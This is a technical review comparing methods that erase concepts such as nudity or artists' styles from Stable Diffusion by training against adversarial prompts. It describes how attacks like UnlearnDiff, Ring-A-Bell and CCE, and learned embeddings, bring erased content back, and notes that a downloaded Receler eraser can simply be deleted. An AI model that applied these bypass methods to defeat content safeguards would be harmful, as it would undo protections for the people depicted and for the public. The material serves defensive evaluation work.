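# Erasing concepts from text-to-image models by training against learned adversarial prompts: Receler, RACE and STEREO

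## What concept erasure changes in an image generator

Concept erasure alters a trained text-to-image model so that it stops producing a chosen target concept, which may be an object, an artist's style, or a kind of content such as nudity. Text-to-image models learn to turn written prompts into pictures from huge collections of captioned web images, which include explicit pictures and the work of living artists. Developers who want such content gone can filter the data and train again, but this takes a lot of computation. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) puts the filtered retraining behind Stable Diffusion 2.0 at 150,000 GPU-hours. On 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate requests, the retrained model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Filtering finished images takes far less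 computation, but anyone who has downloaded the model can switch the filter off.

Erasure modifies the model itself after training. Attackers can still search for unusual inputs that bring the erased concept back, so three methods include that search in the erasure process and train against the inputs it finds. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) attaches a small trained module to the generator, while *R.A.C.E* (Kim, Min and Yang, 2024) and *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) retrain the generator's own weights. All three work on Stable Diffusion and build on ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), an earlier method from Gandikota's group.

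### From prompt to image

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) set out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes its three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. A denoising network produces the image in a compressed form called the latent. An autoencoder converts between latents and full images.

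The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one in a fixed vocabulary. It then processes the whole sequence and outputs one vector per token, adjusted for context. Both kinds of vector are called embeddings. Stable Diffusion uses a ready-made encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, which has 123 million parameters according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). The denoising network, a U-Net, has about 860 million.

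Developers train the U-Net by compressing an image into its latent, adding random noise n, and having the network predict n from the noisy latent zₜ, the prompt embedding c and the timestep t, which indicates how much noise is present. The network outputs a noise prediction ε(zₜ, c, t), and the loss is its squared error, ‖n − ε(zₜ, c, t)‖², averaged over many images, noise samples and timesteps. Concept erasure is meant to change this noise prediction.

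The software generates an image by starting from pure noise, then repeatedly predicting the noise and removing part of it. Huang and colleagues used 50 steps. The autoencoder's decoder then expands the final latent into pixels. The prompt affects the image only by changing the noise prediction at each step.

That influence enters through cross-attention layers, which sit at several resolutions inside the U-Net. Each position in the image supplies a query vector, and each prompt token supplies a key and a value. The layer computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. It compares each position's query with every key, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. For the prompt "a red car on a beach", the positions where a car is forming should put much of their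 weight on "car". The weights for one word across all positions form an attention map, which shows roughly where that word affects the image.

An image generator can also produce a car when the prompt doesn't contain the word. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar car images, generated from prompts with and without the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car when the prompt contained the word, while self-attention, in which image positions exchange information, contributed in both cases.

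One more device matters for erasure. In classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, a single network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt, because the training procedure swaps the prompt for an empty placeholder at random. At each generation step the software obtains both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = unconditional + α × (conditional − unconditional)

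For example, suppose one of the thousands of numbers in a real prediction has an unconditional value of 0.2 and a conditional value of 0.5. At α = 7.5, the setting in the Receler experiments, the guided value is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.45. The difference in brackets gives the direction in which the prompt shifts the prediction. A large α makes the images match the prompt more closely but reduces their variety.

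Newer generators such as SD3 and Flux use a transformer instead of a U-Net (*Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, 2025), so the layer-by-layer details differ. Erasure research has extended to these newer models, with *TEA* (2026) covering both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5.

### The negative-guidance target

ESD reverses the sign of that pull and trains the reversal into the weights. Gandikota and colleagues began with a statement of what the edited model's output should look like:

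P′(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η

P(x) is the probability that the original model generates image x, P(c | x) is the probability that x shows the concept c, and η sets the strength. If x plainly shows the concept, P(c | x) is close to one and the division changes little. For every other image, the division raises the value. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one then makes images of the concept less likely than they were in the original model.

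Bayes's rule replaces P(c | x) by P(x | c)P(c)/P(x). After taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to the image, the term P(c) drops out, since it does not depend on x:

∇log P′(x) = ∇log P(x) − η [∇log P(x | c) − ∇log P(x)]

Such gradients point towards more probable images. A diffusion model's noise prediction estimates the same quantity, apart from a factor that depends only on the noise level, and that factor is common to every term. The formula therefore carries over directly to noise predictions, with an asterisk marking a frozen copy of the original network:

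target = ε\*(zₜ, t) − η [ε\*(zₜ, c, t) − ε\*(zₜ, t)]

This is negative guidance, which subtracts η times the difference that the concept makes from the unconditional prediction. With the earlier numbers and η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. Setting η to zero would give 0.2, and the concept's name would have the same effect as an empty prompt. A positive η pushes the prediction past the unconditional value, away from the concept. Ordinary guidance then magnifies the push when someone uses the erased model. If the unconditional value stays at 0.2, the guided value at α = 7.5 falls from 2.45 to 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.3) = −2.05.

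Training needs the concept's name but no images. The edited copy of the network generates partly denoised latents from the prompt c. The frozen copy processes each latent twice, with the prompt and without it, to produce the target. The optimiser then updates the edited copy to reduce the squared difference between its prediction with the prompt and that target. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 updates. The derivation motivates the target but does not guarantee the result. Ho and Salimans had pointed out that the difference between two outputs of an unconstrained network is not, in general, the gradient of any real classifier, and training only approximates the target at the inputs it samples.

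The effect of erasure also depends on which layers are updated. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so the erasure depends on the prompt. This suits artists' names because it leaves similar styles mostly unchanged. ESD-u changes the other layers and erases the concept regardless of the prompt's wording, which suits nudity because many prompts that produce it never mention it. When Gandikota's group erased Van Gogh with ESD-u, aspects of his style also disappeared from images in other artists' styles. The ESD objective remains a standard baseline, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) restates it as one in a study of newer flow-matching generators.

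Receler trains its added module on the unmodified ESD target. RACE also uses this target but gives the network being trained a perturbed version of the concept's embedding. STEREO changes the target most, splitting the guidance difference into two separately weighted components and, in its final stage, adding a term that steers the model towards content that should be preserved.

### Why other routes to the concept remain

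The ESD loss pushes the model's prediction away from the concept for a single embedding, c, and doesn't directly constrain the prediction for any other input. Some of the effect spreads to similar wordings, but the loss doesn't control how far. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that still draws jeeps after "car" has been erased. They expect the problem to be worst in methods that edit only how cross-attention handles text, because those methods break the link between the word and the picture but leave the other layers able to draw it.

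Adding synonyms to the erasure list does not fully erase a concept, because the U-Net accepts any vector of the right size and the vocabulary covers only scattered points in that space. Srivatsan and colleagues erased "church" together with its synonyms, and a learned embedding still made the model draw churches. Such embeddings come from textual inversion, in which an optimiser keeps the model frozen and adjusts a new vector until the model reproduces what a set of example images shows. Its inventors meant it for personalising image generators. Applied to an erased model, it tests whether the model can still draw the concept.

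*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, the ESD paper, claimed that nobody could circumvent its method, even with access to the weights. Users can't undo ESD by switching off a filter, because it doesn't use one, but they can get around it by searching for new inputs. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the ESD paper, tested such a search on ten objects and three art styles. A classifier recognised the erased concept in 3.6% of ESD-x images made with ordinary prompts and 65.9% of those made with learned embeddings. For ESD-u, the figures were 1.0% and 31.8%.

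Lu and colleagues explain results like these with two idealised mechanisms. In guidance-based avoidance, the model steers away from the concept when the prompt names it but keeps the ability to generate it. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to generate the concept from any input, usually with more damage to related content. They place ESD nearer to avoidance. If a prompt for Van Gogh's style fails to produce it, either mechanism could be responsible, so only tests with other inputs can distinguish them.

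### What an attack varies and what it assumes

An adversarial prompt is an input optimised to make an erased model produce the target concept. Text-prompt attacks use only real tokens, so the result, though often gibberish, can be typed into any prompt box. Learned-embedding attacks give the model a vector directly, which need not correspond to any word. They search a continuous space and are usually harder to defend against, but they require software that accepts vectors, so they don't work on a hosted service that takes only typed text.

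Attacks also differ in the access they assume. A white-box attacker can use the erased model's weights and gradients to optimise an attack. A black-box attacker has neither, and relies on clever wording or on inputs that work against another model and happen to transfer. Kim and Qi call access to the diffusion model rare in real-world scenarios and value white-box attacks mainly as stress tests. That is fair for hosted services, but Stable Diffusion's weights are free to download, and if an erased model is released the same way, attackers will normally have white-box access.

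Of the recurring attacks in this literature, P4D and UnlearnDiff are white-box and work on text. Ring-A-Bell and PEZ also work on text but are black-box, meaning they don't need access to the erased model. CCE (Circumventing Concept Erasure) is a white-box attack on embeddings. These labels describe how an attack is tested more than the attack itself, and *TEA* runs Ring-A-Bell in both black-box and white-box versions. "Robust" therefore means little without knowing which inputs the attacker could supply and what the attacker could see. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) tests several erasure methods with learned embeddings. The concept came back in more than half of the images for many object classes under white-box access, and in fewer than half for most classes under black-box access.

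### How the papers score erasure

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack prompts whose image a detector judges to contain the target concept. Lower is better for the defender. Kim and colleagues use NudeNet to detect nudity, an ImageNet classifier for objects and a classifier fine-tuned on paintings for styles, so the detector's mistakes affect every ASR. Samples are often small. Srivatsan and colleagues test nudity on 95 prompts, so one image changes the ASR by about one percentage point. Kim and Qi's survey uses "erasure success rate" for essentially the same measure, so lower is better there too, despite the name.

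The papers report image quality alongside ASR because a model that produced only grey images would have a very low ASR. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) uses an image-recognition network to encode a batch of generated images and a reference batch, then compares the statistics of the two sets of encodings; lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well each image matches its prompt; higher is better. Both are usually computed on images generated from everyday captions in the COCO dataset.

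FID and CLIP scores are safer to compare within one paper than between papers. Huang and colleagues compute FID on 30,000 captions and report 15.31 for an ESD model with nudity erased, while Kim and colleagues use 5,000 images and report 18.88 for their ESD version. Part of the gap may come from sample size, since FID tends to rise as the number of images falls. The two groups also report CLIP scores on different scales, with values around 31 in the first paper and around 0.8 in the second.

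Locality is the degree to which content other than the target concept stays unchanged. FID and CLIP score measure it only on average, over scenes that mostly have nothing to do with the target. Erasing Van Gogh could make the model worse at imitating similar painters while barely changing either score. More direct tests check specific related concepts. For example, after erasing one of ten object classes, Huang and colleagues generate images of the other nine and count how often a detector finds the right object.

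### The three methods in outline

During training, all three methods run an inner search for adversarial prompts against the current model. This search works on embedding vectors, not words. Only Receler adds a module, called the eraser. Kim and colleagues present RACE as a defence that adds no modules, and STEREO changes only the existing U-Net.

| | Receler | RACE | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2023 | 2024 | 2024, revised 2025 |
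| What training changes | A small eraser after each cross-attention layer, equal to 0.37% of the U-Net's parameters; original weights stay frozen | U-Net weights | U-Net weights |
| What the inner search looks for | Extra vectors to append to the concept's embedding | A small shift of the concept's embedding | A new token's embedding, by textual inversion |
| When the search happens | In alternation with training of the eraser | Afresh within every training step | In a first stage, in alternation with trial erasures; one final erasure of the original model follows |
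| What protects other content | A concept mask, which confines the eraser to image regions where the concept's words are active | No separate term in the basic version; an optional penalty on weight changes | Anchor prompts, sentences that place the concept in a setting worth preserving |

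## Choosing the words that stand for the concept

Receler, RACE and STEREO all start from a short text, such as "nudity" or "Van Gogh", chosen by whoever runs the training. This text affects the ESD target, as well as Receler's concept mask, RACE's inner search and STEREO's anchor prompts. A poor choice could therefore weaken the erasure in several places.

### How well the keyword fits the unwanted images

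Kim and colleagues ran into this problem when RACE was much less effective for "violence" and "illegal act" than for "nudity". They had taken those two keywords from the UnlearnDiff experiments to make their results comparable, and they suspected that the words described the unwanted images poorly. To check, they ran the unmodified Stable Diffusion on prompts from I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a collection of real user prompts that tend to produce offensive images. They then used the CLIP score to measure how closely the resulting images matched each keyword.

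| Keyword | CLIP similarity to the unwanted images | ASR after plain ESD, without an attack | Fall in UnlearnDiff ASR when RACE is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| nudity | 0.658 | 14% | about 30 points |
| violence | 0.533 | 27% | 11 points |
| illegal act | 0.526 | 29% | 5 points |

The better the keyword fitted the images, the more RACE helped. UnlearnDiff succeeded against plain ESD at similar rates for all three keywords (79% to 85%), so differences in initial vulnerability to the attack don't explain this. Even without an attack, plain ESD models produced more unwanted images when trained with either of the two poorly fitting keywords.

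Three data points suggest a relation but do not prove one. "Violence" and "illegal act" have almost the same similarity, yet the fall for "violence" is more than twice as large. The categories also differ in other ways. A drug deal and a burglary share few visual features, so any single phrase for illegal acts might fail. Measurement may also matter, because the paper groups violence and illegal acts with nudity as explicit concepts and names NudeNet, a nudity detector, as the detector for explicit content. A cleaner test would keep the set of unwanted images fixed and change only the keyword, for example by erasing "blood" or "gore" instead of "violence".

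### Adding near-synonyms

If one word covers too little of the concept, erasing more words might help. Kim and colleagues tried this with "nudity", their best-fitting keyword. They found the three terms closest to it in the CLIP text encoder's embedding space ("nude", "nsfw" and "bare") and erased those as well.

Adding the three extra words to RACE lowered attack success only slightly. P4D's ASR fell from 0.49 to 0.42 and UnlearnDiff's from 0.47 to 0.46. On the 142 nudity prompts in the test set, that is about ten fewer images for P4D and one or two fewer for UnlearnDiff. On the ordinary I2P prompts, the rate fell from 0.05 to 0.02. Image quality got worse, with FID rising from 25.16 to 30.97, and the CLIP score on everyday captions dropped from 0.745 to 0.720. Plain ESD had an FID of 18.88, so the extra words raised FID nearly as much as the change from ESD to RACE did.

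One possible reason is that "bare" has many harmless uses, as in bare trees or bare walls, and erasing it may degrade those images too. Kim and colleagues added all three words at once, so we can't tell from their figures which one caused the damage.

Using synonyms also failed in the "church" experiment by Srivatsan and colleagues. Each training step erased either the original word or a synonym, chosen at random. This worked against ordinary prompts, but CCE brought the erased churches back. Srivatsan and colleagues blame a lack of variety among the synonyms. They present sample images but no success rate, so the experiment shows that recovery is possible but not how often it happens.

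In STEREO's nudity experiments, erasing learned embeddings as well as the word "nudity" made the CCE attack much less successful. With only the word to erase, STEREO's final training objective left CCE with an ASR of 46.31%. Adding one learned embedding to the erasure set reduced this to 8.42%, and a second reduced it to 4.21%, while FID rose from 11.58 to 15.70. ESD had an ASR of 86.31% using the same concept, so about half of the total improvement came from the new objective rather than the learned embeddings.

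### Broad and narrow classes

Receler's results for ten object classes show how much the outcome can vary when only the target changes. Huang and colleagues trained a separate model to erase each class label from CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition dataset. They tested each model with a simple prompt, "A photo of" followed by the class name, and with 50 paraphrases written by ChatGPT. The paraphrases often avoid the class name, and one for "airplane" describes a stealth bomber over a desert. The researchers then used GroundingDINO, which detects objects named in a text, to check 150 images for each type of prompt.

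The table gives the percentage of images in which the detector still found the erased class.

| Erased class | Original model, paraphrases | ESD, paraphrases | Receler, simple prompt | Receler, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| automobile | 94.0 | 81.3 | 46.7 | 62.0 |
| bird | 96.0 | 54.0 | 3.3 | 26.7 |
| ship | 65.3 | 32.0 | 24.0 | 20.7 |
| truck | 84.0 | 32.7 | 14.0 | 19.3 |
| frog | 88.7 | 38.7 | 23.3 | 17.3 |
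| airplane | 79.3 | 33.3 | 10.0 | 16.7 |
| horse | 92.7 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| dog | 92.0 | 27.3 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| deer | 98.7 | 40.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| cat | 88.0 | 18.0 | 11.3 | 0.7 |

On paraphrased prompts, Receler's average was 17.6%, but results varied widely by class. The erased class still appeared in 93 of the 150 "automobile" images, compared with one image for "cat". "Ship" was harder to erase than Receler's 20.7% suggests, because the original model drew a ship for only about two thirds of the paraphrases, which makes Receler's rate almost a third of the original.

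The breadth of a concept may explain part of this. "Automobile" covers jeeps, taxis and sports cars, and each of those names may still lead the model to generate an automobile. "Bird" fits this explanation best. With Receler, birds still appear 3.3% of the time when the prompt uses the word itself, and 26.7% of the time when it describes birds in other ways.

Breadth can't be the full explanation, though. Dogs also come in many breeds with their own names, and Receler erased them well. The simple prompt for "automobile" uses the erased word, yet 46.7% of Receler's images still showed one. ESD scored 44.0% on the same prompt, and UCE (Unified Concept Editing), which edits only how cross-attention handles text, scored 46.0%. Since three different methods failed at nearly the same rate, the cause is probably the word or the measurement.

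People usually caption photographs of cars with "car", so "automobile" may have a weaker link to the pictures and give training a weaker signal. Repeating the experiment with "car" as the erased word would test this. Alternatively, the erased models may draw a similar vehicle, such as a van or truck, that the detector classifies as an automobile. Looking through the images would test this explanation.

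### A concept as a cluster with a centre

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, offer a geometric explanation of why one word may not be enough. They treat the noise prediction for a prompt at the noisiest timestep as the prompt's location, because they expect similar concepts to produce similar predictions. They compared "nudity", "naked", "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". In the original model, "nudity" and "naked" were close together and the other three were further away. After ESD erased "nudity", the predictions for "nudity" and "naked" were far from their original values, while those for the other three had changed much less.

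On this account, a concept is a cluster of related expressions around a semantic centre, and the word "nudity" lies away from that centre. Pushing the model away from that one word leaves much of the cluster in place. Li and colleagues conjecture that adversarial prompts lie near the centre, which would explain why they still produce nudity after the word itself no longer does.

Their remedy keeps the word as the thing to erase but changes the erasure target. In place of the word's embedding c, the target uses a learned embedding c′, which they call the adversarial erasure target. An optimiser adjusts c′ to reduce

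‖ε\*(zₜ, c′, t) − ε(zₜ, c, t)‖² + ‖ε\*(zₜ, c′, t) − ε\*(zₜ, c, t)‖²

where the asterisk again marks the frozen original network. The first term draws c′ towards whatever the word currently produces in the model under training. The second draws it towards what the word produced originally. The negative-guidance target then becomes

target = ε\*(zₜ, t) − η [ε\*(zₜ, c′, t) − ε\*(zₜ, t)]

so training pushes the model away from c′. The paper's wording is inconsistent about whether c′ should lie near the centre or far from it, but these equations fit it close to the concept and then use it as the point to move away from.

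For nudity, the change cut UnlearnDiff's ASR against ESD from 76.05% to 26.06%. It also cut the ASR against AdvUnlearn, which already trains on adversarial prompts but keeps ESD's target, from 64.79% to 5.63%. In the full AEGIS method, which also adjusts gradients to protect other content, removing c′ raised the ASR from 8.45% to 52.11% but barely changed FID (17.43 with c′, 17.54 without). RACE's extra keywords gave a much smaller gain and damaged image quality.

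These results are good evidence that the erasure target matters, but weaker evidence that c′ lies at the centre of the cluster. Both terms in the formula for c′ refer only to the original word, not to "sexual" or "erotic", so the optimisation doesn't guarantee that position. The indirect support is that, after training with c′, the predictions for all five words lay further from those of their adversarial counterparts. Li and colleagues also chose the five words themselves, and "impure" is an odd synonym for nudity.

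If this account is right, it helps explain why RACE's extra keywords did so little against UnlearnDiff. Kim and colleagues chose the terms closest to "nudity", which would cover almost the same part of the cluster as "nudity" itself. Terms from further away, such as "erotic", should cover more of the cluster, but they also cover material that a developer may want to keep, so the choice of terms is partly a policy decision. With a learned target, the choice of word matters less, but it still matters because the optimiser fits c′ to the predictions for that word.

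### Checks before training

The following checks are inferences from these results and not a tested protocol. Most need only the original model.

1. Write down what the concept includes. For "automobile", decide whether vans and trucks count. For "nudity", decide whether classical sculpture does. The same list can supply test prompts that never use the chosen word.

2. Generate images from realistic unwanted prompts and compute their CLIP similarity to several candidate texts. Do the same with harmless images. A word such as "person" could score well on unwanted pictures simply because most of them contain people, so the useful candidate is the one with a large gap between the two sets.

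3. Generate images from each candidate text alone. ESD-style training takes its partly denoised latents from that prompt, so if "illegal act" mostly yields vague street scenes, the training will work on vague street scenes. For Receler, inspect the attention maps too, since a word without a clear location in the picture will give a poor concept mask.

4. Look for innocent meanings before adding a synonym, and add synonyms one at a time. Otherwise a rise in FID can't be traced to a particular word.

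5. Run the detector on the original model's images, including near misses such as trucks when the target is "automobile". This gives the starting rate for each set of prompts and shows how many false alarms to expect.

6. If two candidates still look equally good, try both with plain ESD before paying for adversarial training. Li and colleagues measured about one hour for 1,000 ESD steps on a single RTX A6000 graphics card, against 31 hours for the standard version of AdvUnlearn. Test both trial models with the paraphrases and with a learned-embedding attack, because the "church" experiment shows that a set of words can pass the first test and fail the second.

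## Adding an eraser module or changing the model's own weights

Receler erases a concept by adding a module to the model, while RACE and STEREO change the model's existing weights. This choice affects how a developer erases additional concepts and how easily someone who has downloaded the model's files can recover an erased one.

### Inside Receler's eraser

The U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, and Receler adds an eraser after each one. An eraser consists of two linear layers with a GeLU, a smooth non-linear function, between them. It handles each position in the image separately:

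1. The frozen cross-attention layer produces its usual output, a vector h of 320, 640 or 1,280 numbers, depending on the layer.
2. The eraser's first linear layer compresses h to 128 numbers and applies the GeLU.
3. Its second linear layer expands the result to the length of h.
4. The model adds this correction to h and passes the sum on to the next frozen part of the network.

In symbols, with W₁ and W₂ for the two linear layers:

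h′ = h + W₂ · GeLU(W₁h)

Training changes only the erasers. Huang and colleagues put their size at 0.37% of the U-Net, which is about 3.2 million parameters. This matches a calculation from the layer widths, which add up to 12,480 across the 16 layers. Two matrices per layer with an inner width of 128 need 2 × 128 × 12,480 ≈ 3.19 million numbers, plus a few thousand biases. The match also suggests that h is the eraser's only input, because adding a prompt vector of 768 numbers would have made the erasers about 50% larger.

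The supplement's training procedure includes a step for initialising the eraser but gives no starting values, so anyone rebuilding Receler from the paper alone has to choose them. Similar modules often start with the last layer set to zero. In Receler, that would make W₂ zero and h′ equal to h, so training would start from a model that behaves exactly like the original. With random starting values, the erasers would disturb every image from the first step.

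### Why the correction comes after cross-attention

Huang and colleagues chose this position because the prompt enters the image features through cross-attention. UCE edits only the key and value projections, the matrices that turn prompt embeddings into keys and values. This edit can make "a photo of an airplane" produce roughly the same keys and values as an empty prompt. But a description of a stealth bomber has different embeddings, and the edited matrices may treat those much as before. An eraser placed after these matrices can remove the airplane in both cases if the two prompts lead to similar values of h.

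The results on the ten CIFAR-10 classes fit this argument. When prompts named the erased class, UCE and ESD each generated it in 17.1% of images on average, and Receler in 14.9%. With paraphrased prompts, the rate rose to 42.4% for UCE and 39.9% for ESD, but only to 17.6% for Receler. The eraser's position explains little of that gap, though, because an eraser trained with neither adversarial prompts nor the concept mask had a rate of 34.9%, not far below ESD's.

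The eraser's input is also only partly visual. A cross-attention layer's output, before the U-Net adds it back to the image features, is a weighted average of value vectors computed from the prompt, and the image affects only the weights. A strange enough prompt embedding can therefore produce an h unlike anything in the eraser's training, even if the final picture is an ordinary car.

### The weights that RACE and STEREO change

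RACE and STEREO divide the U-Net's weights as ESD does. They change the cross-attention weights to erase artistic styles, as ESD-x does, and the other weights to erase objects and nudity, as ESD-u does. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran both ESD variants on the same tasks in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*, and their figures show the drawbacks of changing each subset.

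| Task and measure | Original model | ESD-x | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 artists' styles erased: celebrities still recognisable | 90.9% | 81.4% | 29.3% |
| 100 artists' styles erased: FID on everyday captions | 14.04 | 15.19 | 17.07 |
| Nudity erased: body parts detected on I2P prompts | 743 | 315 | 123 |
| Nudity erased: FID on everyday captions | 14.04 | 14.41 | 15.10 |

For styles, ESD-u did much more damage than ESD-x but erased only slightly more. The CLIP score between its images and the erased styles was 19.66, compared with 20.89 for ESD-x and 29.63 for the original model. For nudity, ESD-u removed far more, with a slightly worse FID. Using ESD-x for styles and ESD-u for objects and nudity looks sensible on these numbers, but it means that RACE and STEREO erase objects and nudity by changing the weights with the wider side effects. Erasing 100 styles at once is also much harsher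 than erasing one concept, so the damage in the first two rows is not a prediction for a single erasure.

Even changes confined to cross-attention can spill over, and Lee and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. Suppose training changes a key or value matrix by ΔW. A prompt with embedding E then gets keys or values that differ by ΔW·E. To erase the target, this difference must be large for the target's embeddings, and to preserve everything else it should be small for all the others. They model the other embeddings as clusters, where cluster r has centre μᵣ and contains a share πᵣ of the embeddings. Averaged over those clusters,

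average of ‖ΔW·E‖² = C‖ΔW‖² + Σᵣ πᵣ‖ΔW·μᵣ‖²

Each embedding is its cluster's centre plus random scatter. The centres give the second term, which training could reduce to zero by finding a ΔW that maps them to zero. The scatter gives the first term, which no choice of ΔW can avoid because the scatter is equal in every direction. C grows with the amount of scatter. A stronger erasure generally needs a larger ΔW, which raises the first term for every other prompt.

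This result only contributes to an upper limit on how far a cross-attention layer's output can move, and a high limit doesn't prove that the output moves much or that images get worse. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that scatter is equal in all directions. The analysis covers only key and value matrices, so it doesn't apply to the weights RACE and STEREO change to erase nudity.

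Miao, Fang and colleagues argue in *SDErasure* that fine-tuning disrupts the model's parameters, so that prompts for the erased concept give odd-looking pictures and unrelated prompts give worse pictures than before. They attribute this to using the same strategy for very different concepts. If they are right, freezing the original weights would not be enough by itself. Receler's erasers run on every prompt, including those unrelated to the target.

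### Who can take the eraser out

Because Receler's erasers are separate from the U-Net, a developer can switch them off for a trusted user and leave them on for everyone else. At two bytes per parameter, one set of erasers takes up about 6.4 megabytes, whereas a separately edited U-Net takes up about 1.7 gigabytes. A service that has to erase many concepts in different combinations could therefore store one U-Net and many sets of erasers.

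Anyone who has Receler's files can run the model without the erasers, and the frozen U-Net will then draw the target concept exactly as it did before. RACE and STEREO change the model's own weights, so there is no separate part to remove. Someone who has only the edited weights must search for an input that still produces the concept, or retrain the model.

The difference hardly matters for Stable Diffusion, whose original weights are public, but it does matter for a company that wants to publish a new model without releasing the unerased version. Receler suits such a company only if the company hosts the model and keeps control of the software, because users who can only type prompts can't remove the eraser.

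An attacker with Receler's weights could delete the eraser with a line or two of code, so they would have no reason to optimise a prompt against it. White-box tests of Receler are useful for measuring how well the eraser blocks inputs while it is in place, but they don't measure how secure a downloadable model is.

If a module only adds a fixed matrix ΔW to an existing weight matrix W, the developer can publish W + ΔW as a single matrix, leaving no separate module to detach. Receler's eraser can't be merged exactly this way because its GeLU makes the correction non-linear, and no fixed matrix can reproduce that.

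### Running several erasers together

To erase more than one concept, Huang and colleagues train an eraser set for each and average the outputs when generating an image. A user can pick any combination without retraining, but averaging can weaken each eraser's correction. Suppose a model has erasers for "car", "nudity" and "Van Gogh", and the prompt asks for a car. If the car eraser's correction to one feature is −0.6 and the other two contribute nothing, the average is −0.2. With ten erasers, it would be −0.06.

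Averaging two erasers amounts to multiplying each one's output by 0.5, and Huang and colleagues' scaling test suggests that this weakens the erasure. They multiplied one eraser's output by different factors and found that larger factors tend to erase more thoroughly but do more damage elsewhere, while smaller factors do the reverse. At a factor of 2.0, a bird in the corner of one picture disappeared, but some wood turned into a fence.

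Averaging would weaken erasure less if the erasers responded to one another's concepts. Erasers for "nudity" and "erotic" would probably push in similar directions, so their average could stay close to full strength. The effect is hard to predict for unrelated concepts, because each eraser trains only on prompts for its own concept and its output on other prompts is unconstrained. Adding the outputs instead of averaging them would keep each correction at full strength, but it would also add up the unwanted changes.

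Huang and colleagues support averaging only with sample images. They report no success rates for combined erasers and no attacks on them, and they adversarially trained each eraser alone at full strength. We therefore can't assume that robustness figures for a single eraser apply to a combination. A useful test would measure the attack success rate for one concept while adding erasers for other concepts, once with averaging and once with addition.

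### Modules that respond to the input

Other modules vary their strength with the input, so that each acts mainly when its own concept comes up. *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses rank-one adapters called SPMs. Each computes a single number from a layer's input and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number. During generation, Facilitated Transport adjusts each adapter's strength to the prompt. The team tested SPMs on 40 concepts and seven diffusion models, and moved trained adapters between models without retuning them.

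Concept Pinpoint Eraser (CPE) (Lee et al., 2025) adds a low-rank correction to the key and value projections, scaled for each prompt token by a gate between 0 and 1. An attention calculation over the whole prompt sets the gate, so it can open for "Bill Clinton" and stay nearly shut for "Bill Murray", although both contain "Bill".

Like Receler, CPE alternates between erasing and searching for adversarial embeddings. The first stage trains the module to move the target's keys and values towards those of a substitute concept. It also penalises any correction for similar concepts that should survive. The search then freezes the module, R, and optimises several vectors Eₐ, which it adds to the target's embedding E, to make this distance small:

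‖W(E + Eₐ) + R(E + Eₐ) − WE‖

W is the original projection, so a small distance means the altered embedding produces nearly the same keys or values that the target had before erasure. The next stage trains the module to block these embeddings as well as the original ones, and the cycle repeats. Lee and colleagues used 16 such vectors and five stages for celebrities, and 64 vectors and 20 stages for nudity.

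Receler's search compares noise predictions, which requires running the whole U-Net. CPE compares the outputs of individual projections, so each step takes far less compute, and erasing a concept takes under two minutes without the adversarial stages. But this also narrows the search, which would miss an embedding that brings the concept back through different keys and values.

On nudity prompts, CPE's ASR was zero under Ring-A-Bell and 30.28% under UnlearnDiff, compared with 61.70% and 76.05% for ESD. AdvUnlearn did better than CPE under UnlearnDiff, at 21.13%. Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiff both use text prompts. CPE's gate depends entirely on the prompt embedding, so Huang and colleagues' objection to text-side methods applies to it too, and a learned-embedding attack such as CCE would be a better test.

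The gate in GLoCE (Gated Low-rank adaptation for Concept Erasure) depends on image features instead. Lee, Lim and Chun (2025), in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set all its parameters without gradient training. They generate a few images of the target, of replacement concepts, and of similar concepts to preserve, and record the features inside the network. A principal component analysis then finds the main directions in which the target's features vary. For each feature vector X, the module computes

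f(X) = (1 − s)X + s(PX + b)

The matrix P removes the target's main directions and projects the rest onto the replacement's main directions, while b shifts the average. The gate s is close to 1 when X lies far enough along a direction typical of the target, and close to 0 otherwise. The features of the similar concepts determine the threshold, so s should stay close to 0 for them.

Lee and colleagues tested GLoCE on prompts that named one erased and one preserved celebrity, after erasing 50 people. A classifier recognised the erased person in 1.17% of images and the preserved person in 95.17%. Without the gate, those figures were 0.67% and 74.83%, so the gate weakened erasure only slightly and preserved many more of the other faces. For ESD-x, the figures were 17.17% and 13.17%. A gate based on a single direction worked best. With 16 directions, tested in the appendix, recognition of the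 erased people rose to 14.83%, because similar celebrities also scored higher on the wider gate and the threshold had to be raised.

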